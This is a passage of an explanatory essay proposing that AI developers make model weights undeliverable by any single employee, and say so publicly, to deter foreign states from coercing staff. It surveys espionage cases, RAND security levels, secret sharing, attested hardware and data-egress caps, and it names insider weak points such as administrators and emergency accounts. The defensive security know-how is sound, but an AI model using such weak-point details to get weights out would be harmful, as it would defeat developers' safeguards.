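# Deterring coercion of AI lab staff by making clear that no individual can deliver model weights

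## How states put pressure on AI developers' staff, and what they want from them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. An AI developer, or AI lab, is a company that trains the most capable ("frontier") models. It produces the weights by running a training program over a vast body of text and other data on thousands of specialised chips. The program adjusts the numbers a little at a time to improve the model's output. Training takes a lot of money and often months of computing. The resulting weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

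A thief who steals model weights has a working model, whereas one who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to build the engine. The weights thief avoids the cost of training, can run the model out of the developer's sight, and can ignore the developer's rules for customers. Phil Venables, a former chief information security officer for Google Cloud, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that the money needed to train these models makes them even more valuable as intellectual property. In the same article, which Mint republished, the reporters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to seek a valuation above $1 trillion when they first sell shares to the public. A government may care less about the money. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) treats the leading models' weights as national security assets, on the grounds that AI is turning into a military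 technology. The report comes from the consultancy Gladstone AI and draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists.

A state that wants an AI developer's model weights can hack the developer's network or work through someone who already has access. If that person is unwilling to help, the state may threaten them or a family member. One proposed defence is to ensure that no single employee could hand over the weights, and to let the state know this.

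### Why go through a person at all

States also use hacking as an alternative to working through staff. Harris and Harris mention a Chinese hacking group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, and state-backed hackers who obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft that opened sensitive data on its cloud servers. But a hacker must first get past an organisation's defences, whereas an insider, meaning a person with authorised access to its systems, is already past them, whether willing, deceived or coerced. Much of what an insider does while stealing also looks like normal work. Aviv Nahum, who has a commercial interest in the matter because his start-up sells software for spotting insider risks, told the Journal that companies traditionally verify who someone is and then trust whatever that person does next.

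A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that he knew of one flaw that gave users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee take weights off the company's servers undetected. He said staff had flagged both flaws, but they went unaddressed for months. This is one unnamed man's account of past conditions, and Harris and Harris write that most American labs have since improved their security somewhat.

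If he was right, though, the story is as much evidence against coercion as for it. Harris and Harris also relay lab insiders' claims that state hackers and spies were regularly stealing leading models' weights. A state that can do that has little reason to threaten an engineer in San Francisco, who might report the threat to the FBI. Threats become worthwhile when hacking and spying no longer work and a person with access is the weakest point left. So a developer that hardens its network but leaves its staff's access unchanged may unintentionally make its staff more attractive targets. Nobody has measured this effect, so it is only an inference, but it is a reason to think about coercion before cases turn up.

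### Coercion and the other ways in

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening them or people close to them. Most known spying on American technology companies has not involved it. Saudi Arabia bribed Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter employee, with hundreds of thousands of dollars for private data about critics of its government, and he was sentenced to 42 months in prison. Dongfan Chung, an aerospace engineer on the space shuttle programme, acted without being threatened. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How China created a spy network in California. ‘They will try anything’*, he sent documents to a professor in China and asked what else he could do for his homeland. A planted employee also differs from a coerced one, because he takes the job in order to spy.

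Another method, seduction, gets most of the headlines. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, reported that a woman approached a Google AI engineer in a New York gym in 2026. She claimed to come from a town near his and to share his love of climbing, and turned up again near his hotel the next day. Google's security team later told him that she was very probably a spy, and a member of the team said that suspected cases of this kind had almost doubled in a year. Some operations last much longer. According to TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware*, which relays a report in The Times, a former counterintelligence officer described a Russian operative who married an American aerospace employee.

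A spy who seduces an engineer can later coerce him by threatening to tell his wife about the affair. Randy Watt, who runs a security assessment firm, told the Journal that spies may be looking for personal secrets to use as blackmail, as well as technical information.

A bribed employee wants the deal to succeed, so if one route to the weights is shut, he has a reason to look for another, or for a colleague to share the money with. An employee under threat wants the threat to stop, and would be glad to say truthfully that he can't deliver the weights.

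Coercion can also harm employees before any theft, and even if the weights are never stolen. An employee whose father has lost his medical care has already been hurt, whereas one who turns down a bribe is no worse off. Controls on the weights can stop a bribed, seduced or planted employee as well as a coerced one, but they protect the coerced employee's family only if the people making the threats know about the controls beforehand. The proposal therefore mainly addresses coercion, and only partly addresses bribery, seduction and planted employees.

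### The escalation that Gladstone AI describes

Harris and Harris give a detailed account of how China reportedly makes such threats, in particular through the Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service. They write that the ministry uses people's family, financial and other ties to the mainland to press them to collect and report commercial and other intelligence. Intelligence professionals with direct experience of countering these operations told Harris and Harris that the pressure escalates in steps.

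Chinese authorities start with mild pressure, such as making it harder for a relative in China to get some kind of healthcare or denying them a career opportunity. If that doesn't work, they confiscate personal assets, then imprison relatives or make them disappear. The most severe step is physical intimidation on American soil, using infrastructure that China has set up there for the purpose. Harris and Harris add that the pressure extends beyond Chinese citizens to ethnic Chinese people abroad, including some US citizens, especially those with family or money on the mainland.

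If the account is right, the mildest forms of pressure are clever because a clinic appointment that falls through doesn't prove coercion, and an employee could hardly take it to the police.

It is hard to say how far to believe this account, which rests on interviewees whom Harris and Harris do not name. They illustrate it with one story, in which Chinese students in a dormitory reportedly panicked during a power cut around Berkeley because they could not make a compulsory timed check-in. The dormitory's resident assistant told a counterintelligence unit, where a former senior national security executive heard the story and passed it on to Harris and Harris. He qualified the penalties he mentioned, such as a mother's insulin not arriving, with "maybe". The story is also about students and does not involve an AI company. Harris and Harris are arguing for a government-backed project with much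 stricter vetting of researchers, and this account helps their argument. Still, people who have done this work can seldom speak on the record, so anonymity alone is a weak reason to dismiss them.

Researchers who study how governments pursue their critics abroad call threats against relatives at home "coercion by proxy". In 2022 US prosecutors charged Ibrahim Alhussayen, a Saudi graduate student in Mississippi, with lying to federal officials about an Instagram account that he had allegedly used to harass and threaten Saudi critics living in the US and Canada. The complaint pointed to a wider investigation into harassment campaigns against Saudi dissidents in the US and their relatives, according to the Associated Press report *Arrest of Saudi for lying to FBI shows kingdom’s reach in US*, published in The Independent. The same year the Justice Department disclosed a plot by operatives acting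 for the Chinese government to stalk and harass dissidents in the US. Both governments are accused of intimidating people in the US to silence critics, which is a different aim from extracting a company's files.

Newer evidence also suggests that Beijing sees AI specialists' families as something to manage. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need official approval before going abroad, even for a short trip (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026). Those executives work in China, and the aim is to keep their know-how in the country. The policy does make the dormitory story's other example, a brother's travel permit that does not come through, easier to imagine. But the claim that a Chinese engineer's family suffers if he refuses to cooperate while working at an American lab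 still depends on Harris and Harris's unnamed interviewees.

### What has happened in public

As of late November 2026, no publicly documented case shows a state coercing an AI developer's employee into handing over model weights. The documented cases of states pressuring these employees are about other things.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that connects thousands of them into a machine for training large models. Over the same period he was in talks to become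 chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another.

In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out half of that verdict, all seven espionage convictions, because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports the ruling, which left the theft convictions in place. The judge wrote in his order that there was "no indication at trial" that Ding's colleagues in China had government affiliations, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since put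 sanctions on his business network.

Ding wanted to build a company. Nobody threatened him, and no one has alleged that he took weights. But his case shows how much one employee could do with ordinary access. His uploads went on for about a year. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern also used his badge to make it look as though he was at the office while he was in China promoting his company. This is a fairly literal example of the problem Nahum describes with trusting a verified identity.

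The second case is still open. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. Prosecutors say that on 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind the television in a conference room he was not authorised to enter, and that company security found a similar device in his bag on 5 October (National Herald, *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*). The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His first lawyer stressed in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) that this is a recording offence and that he had not been charged with stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent.

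Bloomberg's Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that prosecutors in the bail dispute said a member of the Saudi royal family had been in frequent contact with Alfozan and was trying to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They also report that the Saudi consulate offered to put up his whole bond. His wife and baby flew out the day after the arrest, on a flight that a relative in the Saudi navy had booked. Prosecutors used this to argue that he would flee, while his lawyers said that she had to leave by 12 October under immigration rules. Neither side claims in any of this reporting that anyone threatened him, and if the government's suspicions are right, the inducement was a job.

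The allegations against Alfozan may be wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that his new lawyer wrote in a November motion that prosecutors had admitted to finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for the Saudi state. Prosecutors replied that the lawyer had wrongly assumed their investigation was complete. The judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond on 24 November. He has pleaded not guilty, and The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) gives January as the expected trial date. OpenAI told Fortune that it had no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

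Developers were already warning their staff before that arrest. The Journal reported that OpenAI's training sessions describe a spy who brings a child to a San Francisco playground and chats with an OpenAI parent about work, as well as people who offer money, eavesdrop in cafés or propose an affair. The company tells employees to leave logo clothing at home and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. None of the scenarios in the Journal's account involves a threat to anyone's relatives. The trainers may cover such threats elsewhere, or they may consider them someone else's responsibility.

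The closest case to a state intimidating a technology company's staff involves the data-analysis company Palantir, not an AI developer. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a man they accuse of following and intimidating a Palantir employee at the Russian government's direction. The purpose was to punish the company's support for Ukraine, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Key4biz. If the accusation is true, a state was willing to frighten a private company's employee on American soil, though not to make her hand anything over.

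The lack of known cases of coercion could mean that it is hidden or that it is rare. A coerced employee has strong reasons to keep quiet, and a developer might never notice a successful theft. Intelligence services also keep some cases secret. A former senior official told Harris and Harris of non-public cases in which unpublished Google research reached China, though not how it got there. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, says he is 90% certain that spies are already inside the big labs, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*, which gives no evidence for the figure. But states may rarely threaten AI staff because money, charm and hacking work well enough. We can't tell from the available evidence which explanation is right, so for now a defence against coercion is a precaution against a plausible threat.

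### The proposal

A developer arranges its systems so that no employee acting alone can get a frontier model's weights out of them, and says so publicly in a way that a foreign intelligence service would hear and believe. A service that believes the claim has nothing to gain from threatening any one employee or that employee's family, so it has less reason to try.

The limit applies to every employee, whatever their nationality. Harris and Harris would rely much more on vetting, including detailed questions about where a researcher's relatives live. A senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at leading labs were born abroad. Victor Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego, told the Los Angeles Times that companies need protections that are neutral on race and nationality, and he fears that a witch hunt will drive innocent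 scientists to China. Neutrality also helps security, because if the limit bound only staff with family in China, a hostile service would know to threaten the others instead.

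## How model weights can be put beyond the reach of any one employee

The proposal depends on a factual claim about a developer's systems. In its loose form, that employees can't get at the weights, the claim would be false at any working AI lab. Engineers train the model, serve it to customers and take it apart to study it, and all of that work touches the weights. The form that could be true is narrower. No person with any kind of access, from a data-centre technician to the chief executive, can do any of these things alone:

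- read out a usable copy of the weights;
- approve their own request for one;
- change the controls that prevent the other two.

The condition that no one employee can change the controls is the easiest to forget. A developer could require two signatures for every export of the weights and still employ an administrator who can temporarily turn that requirement off. A state that learned this would have a reason to threaten that administrator.

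An employee who can copy only the encrypted weights, and not the key, can't deliver a usable model. A small fragment of the weights may be useless too. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, says it is unclear whether one per cent of a model's weights would be worth protecting, but warns that this could change.

The claim covers only weights. RAND points out that an engineer can carry a model's architecture (the design that the weights fill in) out of the building in his head. No approval rule stops him. Weights are easier to protect because they are far too large to memorise and few jobs require reading them in full.

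### RAND's five levels and the work since

RAND researchers interviewed more than thirty experts, including senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted protective measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that bear on a single employee |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
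| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, strong encryption, logs of every sensitive action |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted ways of using the weights, limits on how many people have access, two approvals for sensitive code |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware caps on outgoing data, confidential computing, a waiting period for changes |
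| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks or sealed devices for the weights, nobody working alone, no back-up route to a lost key |

A coerced employee doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. RAND places insiders at SL3 and states at SL4 and SL5, but an engineer threatened by an intelligence service combines an insider's access with a state's expertise. A developer that stopped at SL3 would have several of the right rules but not the hardware needed to enforce them against a state. RAND discusses extortion, including threats to a target's family, but its direct remedy, at SL5, is physical protection and counterintelligence support for executives and people who handle sensitive material. This makes them harder to threaten but doesn't remove the reason to threaten them.

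In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected that achieving it would take help from the national security community. Nevo, the RAND report's first author, has since proposed a national effort to achieve it (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). The most detailed newer work comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that started in March 2025 and draws on engineers from AI labs, government and data-centre companies. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adds requirements to an existing government catalogue of security controls and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. NIST, the US standards body that publishes the catalogue, is still writing its own additions for AI systems, which will cover model weights among other components.

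Thiergart and colleagues argue for two-person rules because a private company's vetting has limits against a sophisticated adversary, so the developer should not depend on any one person being trustworthy. This reasoning applies directly to coercion. Vetting would do little to prevent it, since a loyal engineer being pressured through an imprisoned sister would have passed.

### Fewer people and fewer copies

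Each copy of the weights has to be guarded, so the developer starts by reducing the number of copies. At SL2, RAND recommends keeping weights on servers and off laptops. At SL3, it recommends holding them in a few centrally managed places, so that researchers could not simply make another copy for a new project.

At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code against the weights with capped output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, so none of the 20 could make one alone. Everyone's access would also expire unless renewed.

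RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply over how many people should be authorised. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. For deterring coercion, the number of authorised people matters less than how many of them can take the weights alone, because only those people are useful targets for someone seeking the weights. A short list mainly helps by making the other rules workable, since it is easier to check twenty people's requests than a thousand's.

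RAND describes three arrangements that let researchers work while restricting their access to the weights. In the first, they call a small set of functions that the security team has examined, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer. In the second, they run any code they like on a server that lets data out only at a very low rate. In the third, they work freely on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. The SL5 draft builds on the same idea with what Thiergart and colleagues call Weight Enclaves, which are isolated systems inside an isolated network, used only for work that needs the weights themselves.

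### Encryption, and keeping the key out of human hands

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. RAND asks for keys of at least 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so a lab that encrypts a terabyte of weights can guard a key short enough to write on a sticky note instead of the whole terabyte. This protects the weights if a thief takes the disk, but an employee who can read both the file and the key can still steal them, and limits on outgoing data can't protect a key that small.

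So the key has to be stored where nobody can read it. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it on request without releasing it. A server sends the module something to decrypt, and the module sends back the result. Someone with full control of the server can ask the module to decrypt things but can't copy the key. RAND cites as a precedent the private keys of root certificate authorities, the organisations whose signatures are ultimately used to verify the identity of websites. Those keys are extremely sensitive, but the authorities have to use them to provide a service at scale.

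RAND would eventually like to apply the same principle to the weights themselves. It describes a sealed device that holds the whole model, can run it and fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose), and has no function that outputs the weights. Individuals and groups could then reach the weights only through a few predetermined operations. In 2024 RAND knew of no working example. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a ranking by more than twenty leaders from industry, government and civil society that placed developing such a module eighth in importance, so it still had to be built. The ranking isn't fully independent support for RAND's idea, because Nevo and another of the RAND report's writers also worked on the 2026 paper.

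A hardware security module that decrypts the weights for anyone with a valid login still lets a single employee decrypt them.

### Approval by several people, and Shamir's method

Multi-party authorisation closes that gap by requiring at least m of n designated people, the keyholders, to approve before the system acts. Under a 2-of-3 rule, any two of the three keyholders can authorise an action, but none can do so alone.

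A developer can enforce the rule in two ways. It can leave the whole key inside the hardware security module and program the module to count approvals, each signed with a keyholder's own security token. Or it can divide the key so that no keyholder ever has all of it, which security engineers call split knowledge. Thiergart and colleagues accept either method.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better way to divide a key than cutting it in half. When a key is cut in half, each half reveals half the key, and losing either one loses the whole key. Shamir's method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

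Suppose the key is the number 7. The system picks a random number, say 5, and forms the line y = 7 + 5x. The line's height at x = 0 is the key. The three keyholders get the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3. To keep any one height from giving hints about the key, the system divides the result of every sum by a prime number, here 11, and keeps only the remainder.

- Keyholder A gets 7 + 5 = 12, which leaves 1.
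- Keyholder B gets 7 + 10 = 17, which leaves 6.
- Keyholder C gets 7 + 15 = 22, which leaves 0.

When A and B combine their shares, they can calculate that the line rises by 6 − 1 = 5 at each step. Going back one step from A's point gives 1 − 5 = −4, and adding 11 gives 7, the key. B and C can recover the key the same way. Their step is 0 − 6 = −6, which is also 5 after adding 11. Going back two steps from B's point gives 6 − 10 = −4, and adding 11 again gives 7.

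C knows only that the key plus three steps leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 11. If the key were 4, a step of 6 would fit, since 4 + 18 = 22. If it were 9, a step of 8 would fit, since 9 + 24 = 33. Each of the eleven possible keys fits with exactly one step, so C learns nothing about the key from his share alone. A real system uses a prime larger than any 256-bit key, and for a threshold above two it replaces the line with a curve. A 3-of-5 rule uses a parabola, because three points are enough to determine one.

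A keyholder who surrenders his share under threat gives away no information about the key. This is a mathematical theorem, so it doesn't depend on the quality of anyone's software. But the guarantee covers only the shares. When two keyholders combine theirs on an ordinary computer, the whole key appears in memory, where the computer's administrator might copy it. The key therefore has to be both created and reassembled inside a hardware security module.

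The choice of m and n is a compromise. A 2-of-3 rule still works if one share is lost, but under a 3-of-3 rule one ill or frightened keyholder could lock the company out of its own model. A higher m makes it harder to coerce enough keyholders, but it slows every legitimate request.

The person making a request must not count as one of its approvers. Nor should an AI agent that works with that person's permissions, because its approval is in effect the person's own. At least one approver of any operation on the weights should come from the most thoroughly vetted of the staff tiers that Thiergart and colleagues define. They also repeat NIST's advice to rotate approvers so that the same pair doesn't always sign together. These rules help little if the second person approves without reading the request. If a developer wants it to be true that no individual can deliver the weights, it has to give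 approvers time to understand what they are signing and the authority to refuse.

### Decryption only inside attested hardware

Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. On an ordinary server, whoever administers the machine could read them at that moment. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected region of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which administrators can't read.

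The key holder has to know that the region at the other end of the line is genuine. Attestation provides this in a few steps:

1. As the chip starts up, it takes a short fingerprint of each piece of software it loads.
2. It signs the list of fingerprints with a key that the manufacturer put into the hardware.
3. The system guarding the weights checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software that the developer has approved.
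4. If everything matches, it sends the key, encrypted so that only that chip can use it.

If an administrator alters the software, its fingerprint changes and the machine does not receive the key. Attestation therefore shifts control from whoever runs the machine to whoever maintains the list of approved software. If one person can edit that list, the claim that no individual can deliver the weights is false, so the list needs the same m-of-n protection as the key.

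Under RAND's conditions, the key to the weights should originate inside the trusted execution environment and never leave it. The environment should run only signed, audited code, and that code should output only the model's response. The environment should also withstand physical attack, which confidential computing on AI chips did not do in mid-2024. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was the right next step but said it was not yet ready for production use.

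By March 2026 the gap was smaller but remained. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support confidential computing, but Thiergart and colleagues note that the chips' memory isolation and code checks rely on a protected environment in the host computer's main processor. The draft standard would have the AI chip enforce these itself. Commercial designs also still don't promise to resist physical attacks. Operations that are harmless individually may also reveal information in combination. To address this, Thiergart and colleagues suggest fixed bundles of operations that reviewers have checked as a whole, and firmware that lets operations run only in an approved order.

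The industry can't fix these problems quickly. Chip designers have to include security features before manufacturing starts, so a developer that wants them in a few years has to ask now. Confidential computing came fourth in Gekker and colleagues' ranking, which suggests experts still saw a lot left to do.

### Caps on how much data can leave

An egress limit caps the amount of data that can leave a protected network in a given time. It works the same way whoever the thief is and however they got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

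Take a model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each. That is one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Suppose the hardware allows one megabit, 10⁶ bits, out per second:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.

The figure assumes that the thief has the whole connection to himself for three months and that nobody notices. But it overstates how long the theft would take, because a thief doesn't need every bit. RAND points out that models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to four bits, which cuts the time to 46 days. Many models also use only some of their weights for any given input, and a quarter of the total might be enough for dangerous capabilities. With both reductions, the theft takes about 12 days. RAND advises assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the nominal size, which cuts the time to about nine days.

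A cap of one megabit per second is therefore far too high. As an example for SL4, RAND suggests allowing no more than five per cent of the weights' size to leave per year. For this model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 13 kilobits per second, about eighty times less. At that rate, even the copy that is ten times smaller would take two years to send out, by which time the model may no longer be worth much. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and the SL5 draft lists it as an open question. Both recommend enforcing the cap in hardware, for instance with cables that can't carry more, so that nobody can raise it by changing a setting.

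A cap can also apply to individuals. RAND suggests that approved researchers might be allowed one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, a researcher would need 83 years to take out a full terabyte, or eight years for the copy a tenth that size. An employee limited to that allowance can truthfully tell a blackmailer that he could not deliver the weights soon enough for them to be useful.

The bandwidth cap also limits legitimate traffic. One megabit per second carries around 20,000 English words a second as plain text, which is enough for a research group but far too little for a service with millions of users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* partly solves this by compressing the answers. Text compresses much better than weights do, so the developer can then set the cap lower. The most capable models could even sit behind a weaker "gateway" model, sending it only a few bits of guidance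 per question and letting it write the full reply. Thiergart and colleagues also propose that developers remove the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer crosses the boundary.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and inexpensive, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Caps also depend on frontier models staying large, and RAND acknowledges that they would stop working if someone found a way to put dangerous capabilities into a much smaller file. Because a cap on network transfers doesn't stop someone from carrying weights out on a storage device, both documents also restrict those devices. The SL5 draft would require any transfer above the cap to travel on encrypted physical media under guard.

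### Waiting periods, changes to the controls, and emergencies

At SL4, RAND recommends a delay of at least 24 hours between when someone proposes a change to the software that handles the weights and when the change takes effect. The immediate purpose is to stop an attacker who has broken into several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. The delay also helps against coercion. A threat against someone's relatives can easily last longer than a day, so the delay alone doesn't defeat it, but it gives several colleagues time to see the request and block it.

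The same document calls for at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code. It describes it as critical that nobody can bypass this rule, whether through an override feature or by editing the files directly. Other measures help catch anyone who tries. The developer keeps a trusted reference copy of the security software and frequently compares the running version against it. It also sends its logs over a one-way link to a separate machine, so that an administrator can't quietly delete the record of what he did.

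The m-of-n rule must cover adding keyholders, replacing lost tokens and approving the list of permitted software, as well as access to the weights. The systems that enforce the rule need protection too, and this chain of safeguards ends in hardware. In the SL5 draft, AI chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even from someone in full control of the host computer. This is about as strong a foundation as anyone has proposed, but it makes the claim that no individual can deliver the weights depend partly on how well a chip company guards its signing keys.

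Emergency access is the most awkward problem. Many organisations keep a special account for use when normal access fails, and one engineer on call can often open it. If that account reaches the weights, the claim that no individual can deliver them is untrue, however good the other controls are. At SL5, RAND recommends having no alternative way to recover any key that protects the weights, so if the key is lost, the data are lost forever. It also recommends putting security ahead of keeping the service running, so nobody connects an outside device to the isolated network to fix an urgent fault.

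Most companies would be reluctant to risk losing a model that was expensive to train. Secret sharing reduces that risk because spare shares protect against loss without creating a back door. Under a 3-of-7 rule, the key can be recovered even if four keyholders lose their shares, but no keyholder can recover it alone. Emergency access then follows the ordinary procedure, with enough keyholders spread across time zones that three can be reached at any hour. This is slower than giving one person emergency access, so some outages will last longer.

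### What researchers give up

Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves. Researchers often write a few lines of code, look at the result and try again, many times a day, but in an enclave each attempt would first have to pass testing and be signed. Enclaves would also rule out much standard software. RAND doubted that popular machine-learning platforms could pass a strict security review, because they depend on many other packages, and it expected that securing them or building replacements would take a very large effort.

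Training one model across several data centres would also be harder, because each Weight Enclave has to sit in a single facility and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Whenever training updates exceed the cap, the developer would have to send them on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that the sites could synchronise once a day this way. They admit that distributed training may be infeasible under the rule, and they ask for better ideas.

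These restrictions are hardest on interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings. RAND notes that popular interpretability tools give full access to the weights, which breaks its rules even at SL3. Output caps also limit their work. If a model has 100 layers, and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every word fragment it processes, recording them all takes two megabytes per fragment. A monthly allowance of one gigabyte would then run out after 500 fragments, which is less than a page of text. These researchers would have to do their analysis inside the protected environment and take out only the conclusions. This is possible, but it makes it harder to share raw data with colleagues elsewhere.

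Modifying a model is somewhat easier to reconcile with the rule. RAND suggests that two functions would support a lot of fine-tuning. One runs data forward through the model and returns the final layer's output, and the other takes corrections to that output and passes them back through the model. Neither returns the weights. But researchers are hired to find new methods, and anyone whose method needs a third function has to wait for the security team to examine that function.

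The draft standard applies in full only to models above a capability threshold that the developer sets, so researchers could develop a technique on a weaker model and bring it into the enclave once it works. Experiments that the strongest models write and run on their own would take place in confined machines outside the enclaves, without the full human review.

Nobody seems to know how much these measures would slow a lab down. RAND's interviewees gave widely varying estimates of costs and benefits, and they disagreed most about the measures that would most affect productivity, collaboration and culture. To guard against coercion, a developer could adopt the parts of SL5 that limit what a single employee can do without adopting the rest. Approval rules for copying the weights and changing the controls are a small burden, since most staff never need to do either. The enclaves and signed code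 are a much larger burden, but the developer needs something like them to stop someone with legitimate access from extracting the weights in the course of normal work.

### The people who are hardest to bring under the rule

Researchers are in some ways easier to restrict than people whose jobs are to run the controls or handle the machines, because a developer can take away researchers' ability to read the weights and still let them do most of their work.

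A two-person rule requires approval from two accounts, so a security administrator who can create accounts or reset credentials may be able to supply both approvals. The developer therefore has to require several people's approval to enroll a keyholder, so that no administrator can do it alone. This is hard in a small team, where often only one or two people understand the whole system.

Technicians who handle the hardware are hard to guard against because the chips' own protection is weakest against physical attack. The controls therefore rely on physical supervision. The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be present at all times in any area that gives access to the protected network, and an escort for everyone without the highest clearance, including suppliers. RAND goes further at SL4 and would set up the guarding so that even two people together could not reach the machines without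 further approval. Large data centres need constant repairs, so these rules mean many more staff and slower work.

Cloud companies' staff don't work for the developer, which can't vet them or watch them at work. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is serving customers, describes how that service has to run on rented chips in shared data centres in many places, using the same unchanged weights for millions of requests. At SL3, RAND allows no third-party service to access the weights. It suspected that standard cloud services could not meet its SL4 requirements for isolation, though a more tailored service might. Confidential computing is the most promising way to restrict cloud staff because it doesn't rely on the cloud company's discipline, but it protects the weights less well against someone with physical access to the chip than against someone working through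 software.

Executives rarely touch the systems but can give orders to those who do. A keyholder may well approve a request if the chief executive orders it, and a hostile intelligence service would know that. Software can't fully solve this. RAND recommends giving the security team the power to overrule other managers, and telling all staff how to report suspected illegitimate access outside the company, for instance to the FBI, if a senior official is involved. A chief executive who accepts this arrangement gives up some authority, but others then have little to gain by threatening his children to get the weights.

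## The case for telling adversaries that no employee can deliver the weights

Putting model weights beyond the reach of any one employee protects the weights whether or not outsiders know about it. The case for telling outsiders is that this also protects employees from coercion. The argument draws on Cold War strategists' work on Soviet tanks, blackmail and voter intimidation, and on later writing about hacking. Applying this reasoning to the staff of AI developers is an inference.

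### Denial and punishment

To deter someone is to persuade him not to act by changing what he expects to gain or lose. The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of doing this in a 1959 monograph and again in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation after an attack, while deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that the attack would fail. In the Cold War, NATO could try to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by threatening nuclear retaliation (punishment) or by keeping enough conventional troops there to stop it (denial).

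Snyder also distinguished deterrence, which works on the enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's ability to do damage, according to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. An approval rule for copying the weights is a defence when it blocks a coerced engineer's request. It becomes a deterrent only if a foreign intelligence service hears about it and decides not to threaten the engineer.

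Yamashita draws on the 1959 monograph to compare deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, and finds denial more credible. A government may hesitate to carry out a punishment that invites retaliation, but it has little reason to hesitate over defending itself. If Washington learned that Chinese officials were threatening an engineer's father, it would have to decide whether the case was worth a diplomatic quarrel. Nobody has to make that decision when an approval rule blocks a request.

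An attacker can also estimate more easily what it faces under denial, because a lot of official information is available, but this advantage depends on publicity. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) likewise holds that attackers must know what the defender can do. If a developer says nothing about its controls, they can still protect the weights but won't deter attackers.

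### Why inability helps the person threatened

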